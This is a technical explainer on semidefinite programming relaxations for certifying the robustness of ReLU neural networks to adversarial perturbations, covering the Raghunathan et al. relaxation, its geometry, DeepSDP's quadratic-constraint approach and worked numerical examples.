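# Semidefinite programming relaxations for neural network verification

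## What is being verified, and what is a semidefinite program?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a given set. The most studied case is image classifiers. A change to a picture that a person would not notice can make a classifier assign the wrong label, and researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot rule them out, because the set of permitted inputs is infinite. Semidefinite relaxations are one family of verification methods. They replace the hard question about the network with an easier optimisation problem over matrices, whose answer bounds the answer to the hard one. These bounds can be much tighter than those from the more common linear methods, but they take much more computation.

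Interest in proofs grew partly because defences without them failed. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) introduced the relaxation that many later papers build on. They note that attackers broke one published defence within five days and seven others from a single 2018 conference. Verification also has uses outside image recognition. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, among other properties, that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

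### The robustness question

A ReLU network passes its input through a series of layers. Each hidden unit computes a, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, a). The last layer gives one score per class, and the network labels the input with the highest-scoring class.

Take a clean input x̄ whose correct label is ȳ, and a perturbation radius ε. In the ℓ∞ version of the problem an attacker may move every coordinate of x̄ by at most ε, so the permitted inputs form a box. In the ℓ2 version the attacker may move x̄ by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, and they form a ball. Write f_y(x) for the score of class y at input x. The margin of a wrong class y is its score minus the score of the right class, and the quantity of interest is the largest margin the attacker can reach:

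m_y = maximum of f_y(x) − f_ȳ(x) over all x within ε of x̄.

The network is robust at x̄ if m_y is negative for every wrong class y. With ten classes, this means solving nine maximisation problems per image. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* that this quickly becomes a burden on datasets with hundreds or thousands of classes. They subtract the scores in the opposite order and check that the minimum is not negative. Both conventions are common and describe the same problem.

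The permitted inputs form a convex set and the margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so these parts of the problem are easy. The difficulty comes entirely from the hidden units, because the graph of max(0, a) is a bent line, which is not a convex set.

### Why exact answers are expensive

A ReLU unit with a positive input is active and passes the input on unchanged, while one with a negative input is inactive and outputs zero. Fixing which units are active makes the network linear, so a linear program can answer the verification question. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, and Katz and colleagues observed that naive case-splitting runs into this exponential growth in practice as well as in theory.

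No known method solves the verification problem efficiently in the worst case, and there is good reason to think none exists. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a network maps some input in a given set to an output in another given set is NP-complete. Their proof had gaps, including a component that was meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 but allowed every value in between. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

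Their construction starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of choosing true or false for n variables so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". Give the network one input x_i between 0 and 1 for each variable, and let it compute

Σ_i |x_i − ½| − Σ_clauses max(0, 1 − s),

where s adds up the three entries of the clause, counting x_i for a plain variable and 1 − x_i for a negated one. Two ReLU units produce each absolute value. The first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every x_i is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum vanishes only if every clause has at least one true entry. So the output can reach n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution. The inputs here fill a box of radius ½ around the point (½, …, ½), which means that maximising one output of a one-layer network over an ℓ∞ box, the same form as the robustness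 question, is already as hard as 3-SAT.

Even an approximate answer is hard to compute in general. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, which grows with the problem size. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out methods that do well on the networks people actually train, and the field focuses on such methods.

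### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. A sound verifier is also complete if its failure to prove a property means that some input violates it. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) describes the choice between complete and incomplete verifiers as a trade-off between scalability and tightness, because complete verifiers do not scale to common network sizes and incomplete ones often give bounds too loose to be useful.

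The incomplete verifiers discussed here compute an upper bound on m_y. If the bound is negative, m_y is negative too and the proof is done. If the bound is zero or positive, the result is inconclusive, because either the network is vulnerable or the bound is loose.

The strongest current tools combine the two approaches. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN won first place. It uses fast linear bounds inside branch and bound, an exact search that splits the problem into cases and discards those that a bound settles. The scoring reflects how much the community cares about soundness, since a correct result earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The word "proved" needs a caveat, because many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, while the networks run in floating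 point. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that for inputs very close to a decision boundary, the verdict can depend on such numerical details.

### Bounding a network with lines

Almost every relaxation begins with activation bounds, which are lower and upper limits on each unit's value over the permitted inputs. Interval arithmetic is the method that requires the least computation. It calculates the upper limit of a weighted sum from the upper limits of the inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights, and does the reverse for the lower limit. It then applies max(0, ·) to both limits and repeats the process for the next layer.

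A small network from Raghunathan and colleagues shows the weakness of interval arithmetic. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1 here, and two hidden units, z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). The aim is to find an upper bound on z₁ + z₂. Interval arithmetic finds that both weighted sums lie between −2 and 2, so each unit is at most 2 and the total is at most 4. The true maximum is 2, because the first unit reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1 and the second only if x₂ = −1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it bounds each unit separately.

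Suppose the input a of a ReLU unit lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the unit is always active, and if u ≤ 0 it is always inactive. In both cases it is stable, and a linear equation describes it exactly. If l < 0 < u the unit is unstable. The triangle relaxation, which Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, trace to a 2017 paper by Ehlers, replaces the equation z = max(0, a) with three inequalities:

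z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

The third is the straight line joining the two ends of the bent graph. Together they form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its area is −lu/2, so loose activation bounds make the relaxation loose. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of a single unit. Replacing each ReLU with these inequalities turns the robustness problem over an ℓ∞ box into a linear program (LP). In the example, the upper line is z ≤ (a + 2)/2 for both units, and the LP bound on z₁ + z₂ is 3. This is tighter than 4 but still above the true maximum of 2, because the relaxation treats each unit separately. The tightest relaxation of the entire network would remove this error, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes that finding it is no easier than solving the original problem.

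Linear bound propagation gets a similar bound without an LP solver. It keeps one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound for each unit. To bound the output from above, it works backwards from the output, replacing each unit that has a positive weight with its upper bound and each unit that has a negative weight with its lower bound, until only the network's inputs remain. In the example this gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. In general, the maximum of a linear function over an ℓ∞ box is its value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a version that chooses each unit's lower bound separately. CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network of more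 than 10,000 neurons.

### How results are reported

Papers usually summarise a verifier's performance by its verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a stated ε. The true robust accuracy is normally out of reach, so authors set a second number beside it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises a wrong class's margin and pulls it back into the permitted set whenever it leaves. PGD accuracy is the share of inputs that survive. The attack can miss adversarial examples and the verifier can miss proofs, which gives

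verified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ PGD accuracy.

The true robust accuracy lies between the verified accuracy and the accuracy under PGD, so the wider the gap between those two, the less we know about it. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) studied a convolutional network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1. The network classified 99.1% of 500 clean test images correctly, and 95.2% survived PGD. The LP relaxation verified only 0.4%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.4% to 95.2%. Their semidefinite bound raised the verified figure to 87.8%.

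The remaining 7.4 points may reflect a loose bound, a weak attack or both. Raghunathan and colleagues studied this kind of gap on an earlier, smaller network. After the attack, the correct class outscored the next-highest class by an average of 1.2 on images their method could not certify, compared with 4.5 on images it could. They suspected that a stronger attack would succeed on some of the uncertified images.

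Dathathri and colleagues call the network in the 0.4% example verification-agnostic because it was not trained to be easy to verify. Its developers used adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. This makes it harder to fool but doesn't make proofs easier to find. The LP relaxation does far better on a network trained to suit it. For one such MNIST network, it verified 79.4% of images, compared with a PGD accuracy of 81.2%, though clean accuracy was only 92.8%. Unstable neurons explain at least part of this difference. Raghunathan and colleagues found that, for a typical input, 20% of the hidden units switched between active and inactive in a network trained for LP bounds, compared with 75% in a network trained for a different certificate.

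Dathathri and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on training every network to be easy to verify. Doing so rules out training methods that may produce more robust networks, and production training pipelines are often hard to modify. The property being verified also sometimes involves a second learned network, such as one that generates realistic lighting changes, and the verifier has to handle that network too.

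### Positive semidefinite matrices and semidefinite programs

A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite, written M ⪰ 0, if it has no negative eigenvalue, or equivalently if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. A 2×2 matrix with rows (p, q) and (q, r) is positive semidefinite exactly when p ≥ 0, r ≥ 0 and pr ≥ q². For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is positive semidefinite because its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) is not, because its eigenvalues are 3 and −1, and v = (1, −1) gives vᵀMv = −2.

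For any fixed v, vᵀMv is linear in the entries of M, so the condition M ⪰ 0 is equivalent to infinitely many linear inequalities, vᵀMv ≥ 0, one for each v. The matrices that satisfy them form a convex set. This set can have a curved boundary, which a finite list of linear inequalities cannot reproduce. For example, the matrix with rows (1, x) and (x, X) is positive semidefinite exactly when X ≥ x², which is the region on and above a parabola.

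A semidefinite program (SDP) maximises or minimises a linear function of the entries of a matrix P, subject to finitely many linear equations and inequalities on those entries and the condition that P is positive semidefinite (P ⪰ 0). If P must also be diagonal, this condition only requires the diagonal entries to be nonnegative, and the problem is an ordinary linear program. For example, suppose we want to maximise x subject to X ≤ 4, with the matrix of rows (1, x) and (x, X) positive semidefinite. The matrix condition means that x² ≤ X, so x² ≤ 4 and the maximum is 2.

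Here X stands in for x², but the two need not be equal. This slack is harmless in this example. If the constraint were X ≥ 4, however, x = 0 and X = 4 would satisfy it even though 0² is less than 4. Semidefinite relaxations of neural networks lose tightness through the same kind of slack.

### Why any admissible multipliers give a valid bound

Suppose the task is to maximise φ(x) subject to constraints g_k(x) ≥ 0. Choose a multiplier λ_k ≥ 0 for each constraint and form the Lagrangian

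L(x, λ) = φ(x) + Σ_k λ_k g_k(x).

The added terms are non-negative at any x that satisfies the constraints, so φ(x) ≤ L(x, λ). The unconstrained maximum of L over x is therefore an upper bound on the constrained maximum of φ. This holds for any non-negative multipliers λ, and the dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the smallest bound.

The example above, written as maximising x subject to 4 − x² ≥ 0, has the Lagrangian x + λ(4 − x²). For λ > 0, its maximum over x is 4λ + 1/(4λ). Taking λ = 1, ½ and ¼ gives correct upper bounds of 4.25, 2.5 and 2, the last of which is the true optimum.

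Semidefinite matrices also appear in the dual. A number t is a valid bound for a given λ if t − x − λ(4 − x²) is never negative, which holds exactly when the matrix with rows (t − 4λ, −½) and (−½, λ) is positive semidefinite. Finding the best bound is therefore an SDP. The same step works for any problem with a quadratic objective and quadratic constraints, and a ReLU can be written with such constraints.

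A proof of robustness needs only some multipliers whose bound is below zero, so a solver can stop as soon as it finds them, however far they are from optimal. Dathathri and colleagues built their solver around this fact. A solver that searches for the matrix P instead can't stop early in this way, because a P that satisfies all the constraints without being optimal gives a value below the relaxation's maximum, and a negative value there proves nothing about the network.

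## How is a ReLU network turned into a semidefinite program?

The hidden units are the only nonconvex part of the verification problem. Raghunathan and colleagues (2018) rewrite each unit as quadratic constraints, then apply a standard relaxation for quadratic problems. Newer work still uses the resulting program as a reference point. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) call it the canonical SDP in *(DNN)^2* and compare their own tighter relaxation with it.

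### Writing a ReLU with quadratic constraints

Let x be the input of a ReLU unit and z its output. Then z = max(0, x) holds exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z(z − x) = 0.

The equation allows only z = 0 and z = x, and the inequalities require the larger of the two. If x = −2, the candidates are 0 and −2, and z ≥ 0 excludes −2. If x = 2, they are 0 and 2, and z ≥ x excludes 0.

This encoding has several versions. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) uses z(z − x) ≤ 0, which is equivalent because z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x already make the product nonnegative. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) splits each unit into a positive part z and a negative part z − x, both nonnegative, whose product is zero. For the "leaky" ReLU, max(αx, βx)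 with α < β, *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) uses z ≥ αx, z ≥ βx and (z − αx)(z − βx) = 0.

The limits on the input also become quadratic. A number x lies between l and u exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which rearranges to

x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

In the original problem, this constraint is another way to write l ≤ x ≤ u. In the relaxation, it also bounds the variable that replaces x².

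The verification problem is now a quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP), whose objective and constraints contain only linear terms, squares and products of two variables, but it is exactly as hard to solve as before.

### From products to matrix entries

The next step gives every product its own variable. Let v be the vector of the constant 1, the inputs and the activations, and let P = vvᵀ. Let P[ab] be the entry in the row of a and the column of b, and P[a] the entry in the row of the constant 1 and the column of a. When P = vvᵀ, P[ab] equals ab and P[a] equals a.

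The two-unit network from the previous section, with z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and inputs between −1 and 1, has v = (1, x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂) and a 5×5 matrix P. The quadratic constraint on the first unit, z₁² = z₁(x₁ + x₂), becomes

P[z₁z₁] = P[x₁z₁] + P[x₂z₁],

which is linear in the entries of P. The limits on the inputs become P[x₁x₁] ≤ 1 and P[x₂x₂] ≤ 1.

The only remaining difficulty is the requirement P = vvᵀ. A matrix P can be written this way, with the first entry of v equal to 1, exactly when its top-left entry is 1, it is positive semidefinite and it has rank one. The first two conditions are convex but the third is not. For example, the average of the rank-one matrices built from v = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) is the 2×2 identity matrix, which has rank two. The Shor relaxation drops the rank condition and keeps P ⪰ 0. The same method works for any QCQP.

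Every real input still gives a feasible P, so the relaxed maximum is a valid upper bound on the margin. Dropping more constraints keeps the bound valid for the same reason, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) does this to build a looser variant of the 2018 program. If an optimal P has rank one, the bound is exact, and the first row of P contains an input that attains it.

### The one-layer and multi-layer programs

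Take a network with one hidden layer, inputs x_k between l_k and u_k, and hidden units z_j = max(0, Σ_k W_jk x_k). For a wrong class, let c_j be the weight of z_j in its margin. The relaxation is:

maximise Σ_j c_j P[z_j]

subject to

- P[z_j] ≥ 0 and P[z_j] ≥ Σ_k W_jk P[x_k] for every hidden unit j,
- P[z_jz_j] = Σ_k W_jk P[x_kz_j] for every hidden unit j,
- P[x_kx_k] ≤ (l_k + u_k)P[x_k] − l_k u_k for every input k,
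- P[1] = 1 and P ⪰ 0.

Here P[1] is the top-left entry. An earlier semidefinite method by the same three researchers bounds the network's gradient instead and applies only to networks with one hidden layer. The 2018 program extends to any number of layers, because each layer depends on the one before it in the same way that the hidden layer depends on the input.

For L hidden layers, let x⁰ be the input and xⁱ the vector of outputs of layer i. Let W and b be the weights and constants that lead into the layer in question. The vector v now contains 1 and all of x⁰, x¹, …, xᴸ, and the program is:

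maximise Σ_j c_j P[xᴸ_j]

subject to

- P[xⁱ_j] ≥ 0 and P[xⁱ_j] ≥ Σ_k W_jk P[xⁱ⁻¹_k] + b_j for every unit j in layers 1 to L,
- P[xⁱ_jxⁱ_j] = Σ_k W_jk P[xⁱ⁻¹_kxⁱ_j] + b_j P[xⁱ_j] for the same units,
- P[xⁱ_kxⁱ_k] ≤ (lⁱ_k + uⁱ_k)P[xⁱ_k] − lⁱ_k uⁱ_k for every entry k of layers 0 to L − 1,
- P[1] = 1 and P ⪰ 0.

If the output layer has constants too, the objective includes their difference. The limits l and u describe the permitted inputs in layer 0 and bound the activations in the hidden layers, where another method must supply them first.

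Apart from P ⪰ 0, the constraints involve only single variables, their squares, and products of units in neighbouring layers. Only P ⪰ 0 relates products of two units in the same layer, such as P[z₁z₂] in the small example, to the other entries of P. It is also the only link between units in the same layer beyond the inputs they share.

The matrix P is large even for small networks. Two of the three networks in the 2018 experiments had 784 inputs and a single hidden layer of 500 units, which gives P 1,285 rows and about 826,000 distinct entries. Removing stable units makes the matrix somewhat smaller. In *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026) do this before relaxing the problem. They fold the active units into the objective, so only the unstable units keep a quadratic constraint.

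Dathathri and colleagues use the multipliers of the previous section, attaching one to each of the quadratic and linear constraints above, and minimise the resulting dual bound. They show that its minimum equals the optimum of the 2018 program.

### The geometry of the relaxation

A positive semidefinite matrix P can be factored as VVᵀ, so each entry of P is the dot product of two rows of V. The relaxation thus in effect replaces every number in the network with a vector. For a single ReLU with input x and output z, V has three rows, **e**, **x** and **z**. The condition P[1] = 1 makes **e** a unit vector. The relaxation represents x by **e**·**x**, the coordinate of **x** along **e**, and x² by the squared length of **x**.

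If P has rank one, all the vectors lie on the line through **e**, so each can be treated as an ordinary number. The relaxation also allows vectors that are not on this line. Such a vector is longer than its coordinate x along **e**, so its squared length, which is the variable that replaces x², is greater than x².

The constraints then describe familiar shapes:

- The input constraint becomes ‖**x**‖² ≤ (l + u)(**e**·**x**) − lu. It confines **x** to a ball with centre ½(l + u)**e** and radius ½(u − l).
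- The ReLU equation becomes **z**·(**z** − **x**) = 0, so **z** is perpendicular to **z** − **x**. By the theorem about the angle in a semicircle, **z** lies on the sphere that has the segment from the origin to **x** as a diameter. Its centre is **x**/2 and its radius is ‖**x**‖/2.
- The two linear constraints keep only the part of this sphere whose coordinate along **e** is at least 0 and at least x.

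Zhang describes the last two shapes together as a spherical cap, a piece of a ball cut off by a plane. The cap's greatest height along **e** is the largest output the relaxation allows. It equals the height of the centre plus the radius, or (x + ‖**x**‖)/2. For a fixed positive x, this equals the correct output x only if **x** points along **e**. The longer **x** is, the further the cap rises above the correct output.

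### One neuron worked through

The input constraint allows ‖**x**‖² to be as large as (l + u)x − lu. The relaxed output of a single neuron can therefore reach

z = (x + √((l + u)x − lu))/2.

The triangle relaxation of the same neuron allows z up to u(x − l)/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 3 the limits are:

| x | True output | Triangle | Semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.866 |
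| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.618 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.323 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

For any single unstable neuron, the linear bound is at least as tight as the semidefinite one, because the semidefinite limit is a concave curve that meets the triangle's upper edge at both ends and cannot dip below it in between. The two limits coincide whenever l = −u. For example, if l = −1 and u = 1, the quantity under the root is always 1 and the curve straightens to (x + 1)/2. The semidefinite program can be tighter only when it constrains several neurons jointly.

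The row for x = 0 shows why the relaxation is loose. The relaxation reaches 0.866 with **e** = (1, 0), **x** = (0, 1.732) and **z** = (0.866, 0.866). The stand-in for x² is 3, although x is 0. Brown and colleagues explain such gaps by viewing P as a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each coordinate of these vectors. The first coordinates give x = 0 and z = 0.866, so z(z − x) = 0.75. The second give x = 1.732 and z = 0.866, so z(z − x) = −0.75. Neither pair satisfies the ReLU equation, but the errors cancel, and the program constrains only their sum.

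The semidefinite limit can exceed the neuron's largest possible output. With l = −7 and u = 1, the true output is at most 1, yet at x = 0 the relaxation allows √7/2, or about 1.32. The limit exceeds u for some x in the interval whenever l < −3u. An activation bound on the output fixes this. If z lies between 0 and u, the program can include P[zz] ≤ uP[z]. Since P ⪰ 0 also requires P[z]² ≤ P[zz], the two constraints together give P[z] ≤ u.

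### Why hidden layers need activation bounds

In a deeper network the output vector of one layer is the input vector of the next. If nothing limits its length, the spheres in the next layer grow and the bound loosens. Consider a chain of two neurons,

z₁ = max(0, x) and z₂ = max(0, ½ − z₁), with x between −1 and 1.

The largest possible value of z₂ is ½, and interval arithmetic gives this value. Without an activation bound on z₁, the relaxation allows **x** and **z**₁ to be the same unit vector, perpendicular to **e**. Then the scalar z₁ is 0 but the vector **z**₁ has length 1. The input vector of the second neuron is ½**e** − **z**₁, with coordinate ½ along **e** and length √1.25, so z₂ can reach (½ + √1.25)/2, or about 0.81. Adding the bound 0 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1 gives P[z₁z₁] ≤ P[z₁], so **z**₁ must have length 0 when z₁ = 0. The relaxed maximum then falls to exactly ½.

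In 2018 experiments by Raghunathan and colleagues, removing the constraints from the hidden layers left more than 90% of test points uncertified. This presumably refers to their network with three hidden layers, since their other two networks had only one and the program places no activation bounds on the last hidden layer. The full program left 18% uncertified on the three-layer network, even though its activation bounds came from plain interval arithmetic.

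Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) dispute the value of these constraints. In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, they argue that researchers carried the hidden-layer bounds over from linear methods without a solid reason. They trained 35 MNIST networks with 2 to 16 layers and found that removing the bounds loosened the relaxation only slightly on average and made the deeper programs much easier to solve. They also proved that the program stays bounded without them, since the input constraint and the weights already limit the squares in every layer. However, this limit is multiplied at each layer by a factor that depends on the size of the weights.

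Their evidence on tightness is narrower than their claim. Every hidden layer had only 20 units, and the average covers only the problems that all the compared methods could solve. The tightened program they used as a baseline solved 82% of problems at eight layers and 2% at ten, so the comparison gives almost no evidence about deeper networks. They also compared optimal values and did not report how many images could no longer be verified. The bounds may well be unnecessary in small networks, but the two-neuron chain shows that they can matter even there, and the 2018 result is more relevant to networks of useful width.

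In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) agree with the earlier work that tight intermediate bounds are critical for semidefinite relaxations of deep networks. They add that using the relaxation itself to find those bounds takes too much computation. It would require solving two semidefinite programs per hidden unit, one for the lower bound and one for the upper, so verifiers normally get the bounds from interval arithmetic or linear bound propagation.

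### Other input sets, properties and layers

Nothing in the construction depends on the ℓ∞ box. A different set of permitted inputs changes only the constraints on layer 0, as long as linear and quadratic constraints can describe it. For an ℓ2 ball of radius ε around x̄, the condition Σ_k (x_k − x̄_k)² ≤ ε² becomes

Σ_k (P[x_kx_k] − 2x̄_k P[x_k] + x̄_k²) ≤ ε².

This single linear constraint replaces the separate limits on the inputs. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) uses the same constraint, written in terms of positive and negative parts. For an ellipsoid aligned with the axes, the only change is a weight on each term. Methods that work with separate intervals have to enclose the ball in a box. Chiu and colleagues point out that in n dimensions the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, which is 28 times as far for a 784-pixel image.

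The property to verify can also be quadratic. Suppose we want to know how far a network's output can move from a reference output, measured by squared distance. The outputs are linear in the last hidden layer, so the squared distance contains products of two units in that layer. P has an entry for each product, so the objective is still linear in P, whereas the LP of the previous section has no variables for these products. Dathathri and colleagues used this to verify a stability property of the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a short code into an image. Across a wide range of inputs, their upper bound on the violation was close to the worst violation that PGD found.

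Convolutional layers need no new constraints. A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image, so it is a linear map whose matrix W has many zeros and repeated entries. Average pooling, which replaces each patch of values with its mean, is also linear. Raghunathan and colleagues noted that their program therefore covers convolutional networks in principle, once each convolution is unrolled into an ordinary layer. They tested only fully connected networks because unrolled convolutional networks were too large for their solvers.

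## How do robust-control methods arrive at the same kind of program?

Robust control is the branch of engineering that proves feedback systems safe when one component is nonlinear or only partly known. A standard method replaces the difficult component with quadratic inequalities that its inputs and outputs always satisfy. Anything that follows from the inequalities alone also holds for the real component. In *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019), Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas applied this method to neural networks, treating the activation functions as the difficult components. Their program, DeepSDP, is the Lagrangian dual of the 2018 program of Raghunathan and colleagues, apart from a few constraints.

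### Combining quadratic constraints into one inequality

Let v again be the vector containing the constant 1, the inputs and the activations. Any quadratic function of the inputs and activations has the form vᵀMv for some symmetric matrix M. DeepSDP uses three such functions.

The first describes the permitted inputs. For a box with l_k ≤ x_k ≤ u_k it is

vᵀM_in v = Σ_k γ_k (x_k − l_k)(u_k − x_k), with every γ_k ≥ 0,

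which is nonnegative for every permitted input. For an ellipsoid ‖Ax + b‖ ≤ 1, a single term μ(1 − ‖Ax + b‖²) with μ ≥ 0 is enough. For a polytope, a region with flat faces, Fazlyab and colleagues multiply the inequalities of the faces in pairs.

The second function describes the hidden units. Unit j receives the weighted sum a_j and outputs z_j = max(0, a_j). Giving each of the three ReLU constraints a multiplier and adding them up yields

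vᵀM_mid v = Σ_j [λ_j z_j(a_j − z_j) + ν_j(z_j − a_j) + η_j z_j].

The multipliers ν_j and η_j must be nonnegative, but λ_j can have either sign because z_j(a_j − z_j) is always zero. If activation bounds show that a unit is always active, then z_j = a_j and ν_j can also have either sign. So can η_j if the unit is always inactive.

The third function describes the outputs. To prove that an output f(x) never exceeds d, take

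vᵀM_out v = f(x) − d,

which is positive exactly when the output is unsafe. In the robustness problem f is the margin of a wrong class, and a proof for any d below zero is enough.

The S-procedure, a standard tool of robust control, looks for multipliers that satisfy

M_in(γ) + M_mid(λ, ν, η) + M_out(d) ⪯ 0,

where M ⪯ 0 means that −M is positive semidefinite. If the inequality holds, the three functions add up to at most zero for every v. The first two are nonnegative whenever v comes from a permitted input, so the third cannot be positive, and f(x) ≤ d.

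The matrices depend linearly on the multipliers and on d, so this is a linear matrix inequality, and finding the smallest d that satisfies it is an SDP. The same inequality covers any number of layers, with v containing every layer's activations. Failure to find multipliers is inconclusive, because with several constraints the S-procedure is sufficient but not necessary.

### A certificate worked by hand

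Take a single unit z = max(0, x) with x² ≤ 1. The following identity proves that z ≤ 1:

1 − z = ½(1 − x²) + (xz − z²) + ½(x − z)² + ½(1 − z)².

Expanding the right-hand side confirms it. The first term is nonnegative because x² ≤ 1, the second is zero for a ReLU, and the last two are squares, so the sum is nonnegative.

In DeepSDP's terms, the input constraint has the multiplier ½, the ReLU equation has the multiplier 1, and ν and η are zero. With v = (1, x, z) and d = 1, the three matrices add up to the matrix with rows

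(−½, 0, ½), (0, −½, ½), (½, ½, −1).

The eigenvalues of M are 0, −½ and −3/2, so the matrix inequality holds. Its quadratic form contains the two squares from the identity with their signs reversed: vᵀMv = −½(x − z)² − ½(1 − z)². The eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0 is (1, 1, 1), which corresponds to x = z = 1, the input where the bound is attained.

Other multipliers give weaker proofs or none. If both multipliers are 1, the smallest d that works is 4/3, a correct but loose bound. If the input multiplier is ½ and the ReLU multiplier is 2, the inequality fails for every d. The solver finds the multipliers, and anyone can then check the result by computing the eigenvalues of one matrix.

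### Activation functions other than ReLU

The certificate above uses only xz − z² ≥ 0, not z ≥ 0 or z ≥ x. Since z = tanh(x) also satisfies this inequality, the same certificate proves that tanh(x) ≤ 1 when x² ≤ 1.

The general condition behind this is the sector bound. A function φ with φ(0) = 0 is sector-bounded in [α, β] if

(φ(x) − αx)(φ(x) − βx) ≤ 0 for every x.

A function is in the sector [α, β] if its graph lies between the two lines through the origin with slopes α and β. Both ReLU and tanh are in the sector [0, 1]. The graph of ReLU runs along the edges of the sector, and the constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x on its input x and output z select the correct edge, so the quadratic description is exact. The graph of tanh runs through the interior, but the sector bound allows every point between the two lines. For inputs up to 1, the maximum of tanh is tanh(1), about 0.76, but the sector bound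 allows z = x = 1. The quadratic description of such functions is therefore loose even before the semidefinite relaxation.

Fazlyab and colleagues propose two remedies. The first uses activation bounds to narrow the sector. If x lies between 1 and 2, for example, tanh(x)/x lies between 0.48 and 0.76, and these bounds can serve as α and β. The second places several sectors at different points of the curve and keeps only the region where they overlap. The output z of tanh also lies between −1 and 1, which gives another quadratic constraint, (1 − z)(1 + z) ≥ 0.

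A function is slope-restricted in [α, β] if the line between any two points on its graph has a slope in that range. For two inputs x and x*, the condition is

(φ(x) − φ(x*) − α(x − x*))(φ(x) − φ(x*) − β(x − x*)) ≤ 0.

This also covers the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which has no sector bound of the form above because it equals ½ at zero. Fazlyab and colleagues give its slope range as [0, 1], while Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) use the tighter range [0, ¼] in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*.

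### Coupling neurons that share an activation function

If two units i and j have the same activation function, their inputs and outputs are two points on the same curve. The slope condition therefore applies to the pair. For ReLU it becomes

(z_i − z_j)((a_i − a_j) − (z_i − z_j)) ≥ 0.

The coupled units can be in different layers, so the coupling links parts of the network that the 2018 program connects only through P ⪰ 0 and the layers between them. In experiments by Fazlyab and colleagues, coupling units in different layers tightened the bounds, especially in deep networks, but coupling units in the same layer did not. The computation grows quickly with the number of units, since a network with 500 hidden units has 124,750 pairs. Most of the couplings proved redundant, but the researchers had no method for predicting which ones to keep.

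Brown and colleagues show what the coupling adds. Write n_i = z_i − a_i for the negative part of a unit. Because z_i n_i = 0, the inequality simplifies to

z_i n_j + z_j n_i ≥ 0.

They then split the constraint z_i n_j + z_j n_i ≥ 0 into z_i n_j ≥ 0 and z_j n_i ≥ 0, and present the result as equivalent to DeepSDP. The two versions are equivalent for a real network, since all four numbers are nonnegative. But the relaxation replaces the products with matrix entries, and requiring both entries to be nonnegative is stronger than requiring only their sum to be nonnegative. Their version is therefore at least as tight as DeepSDP and can be tighter.

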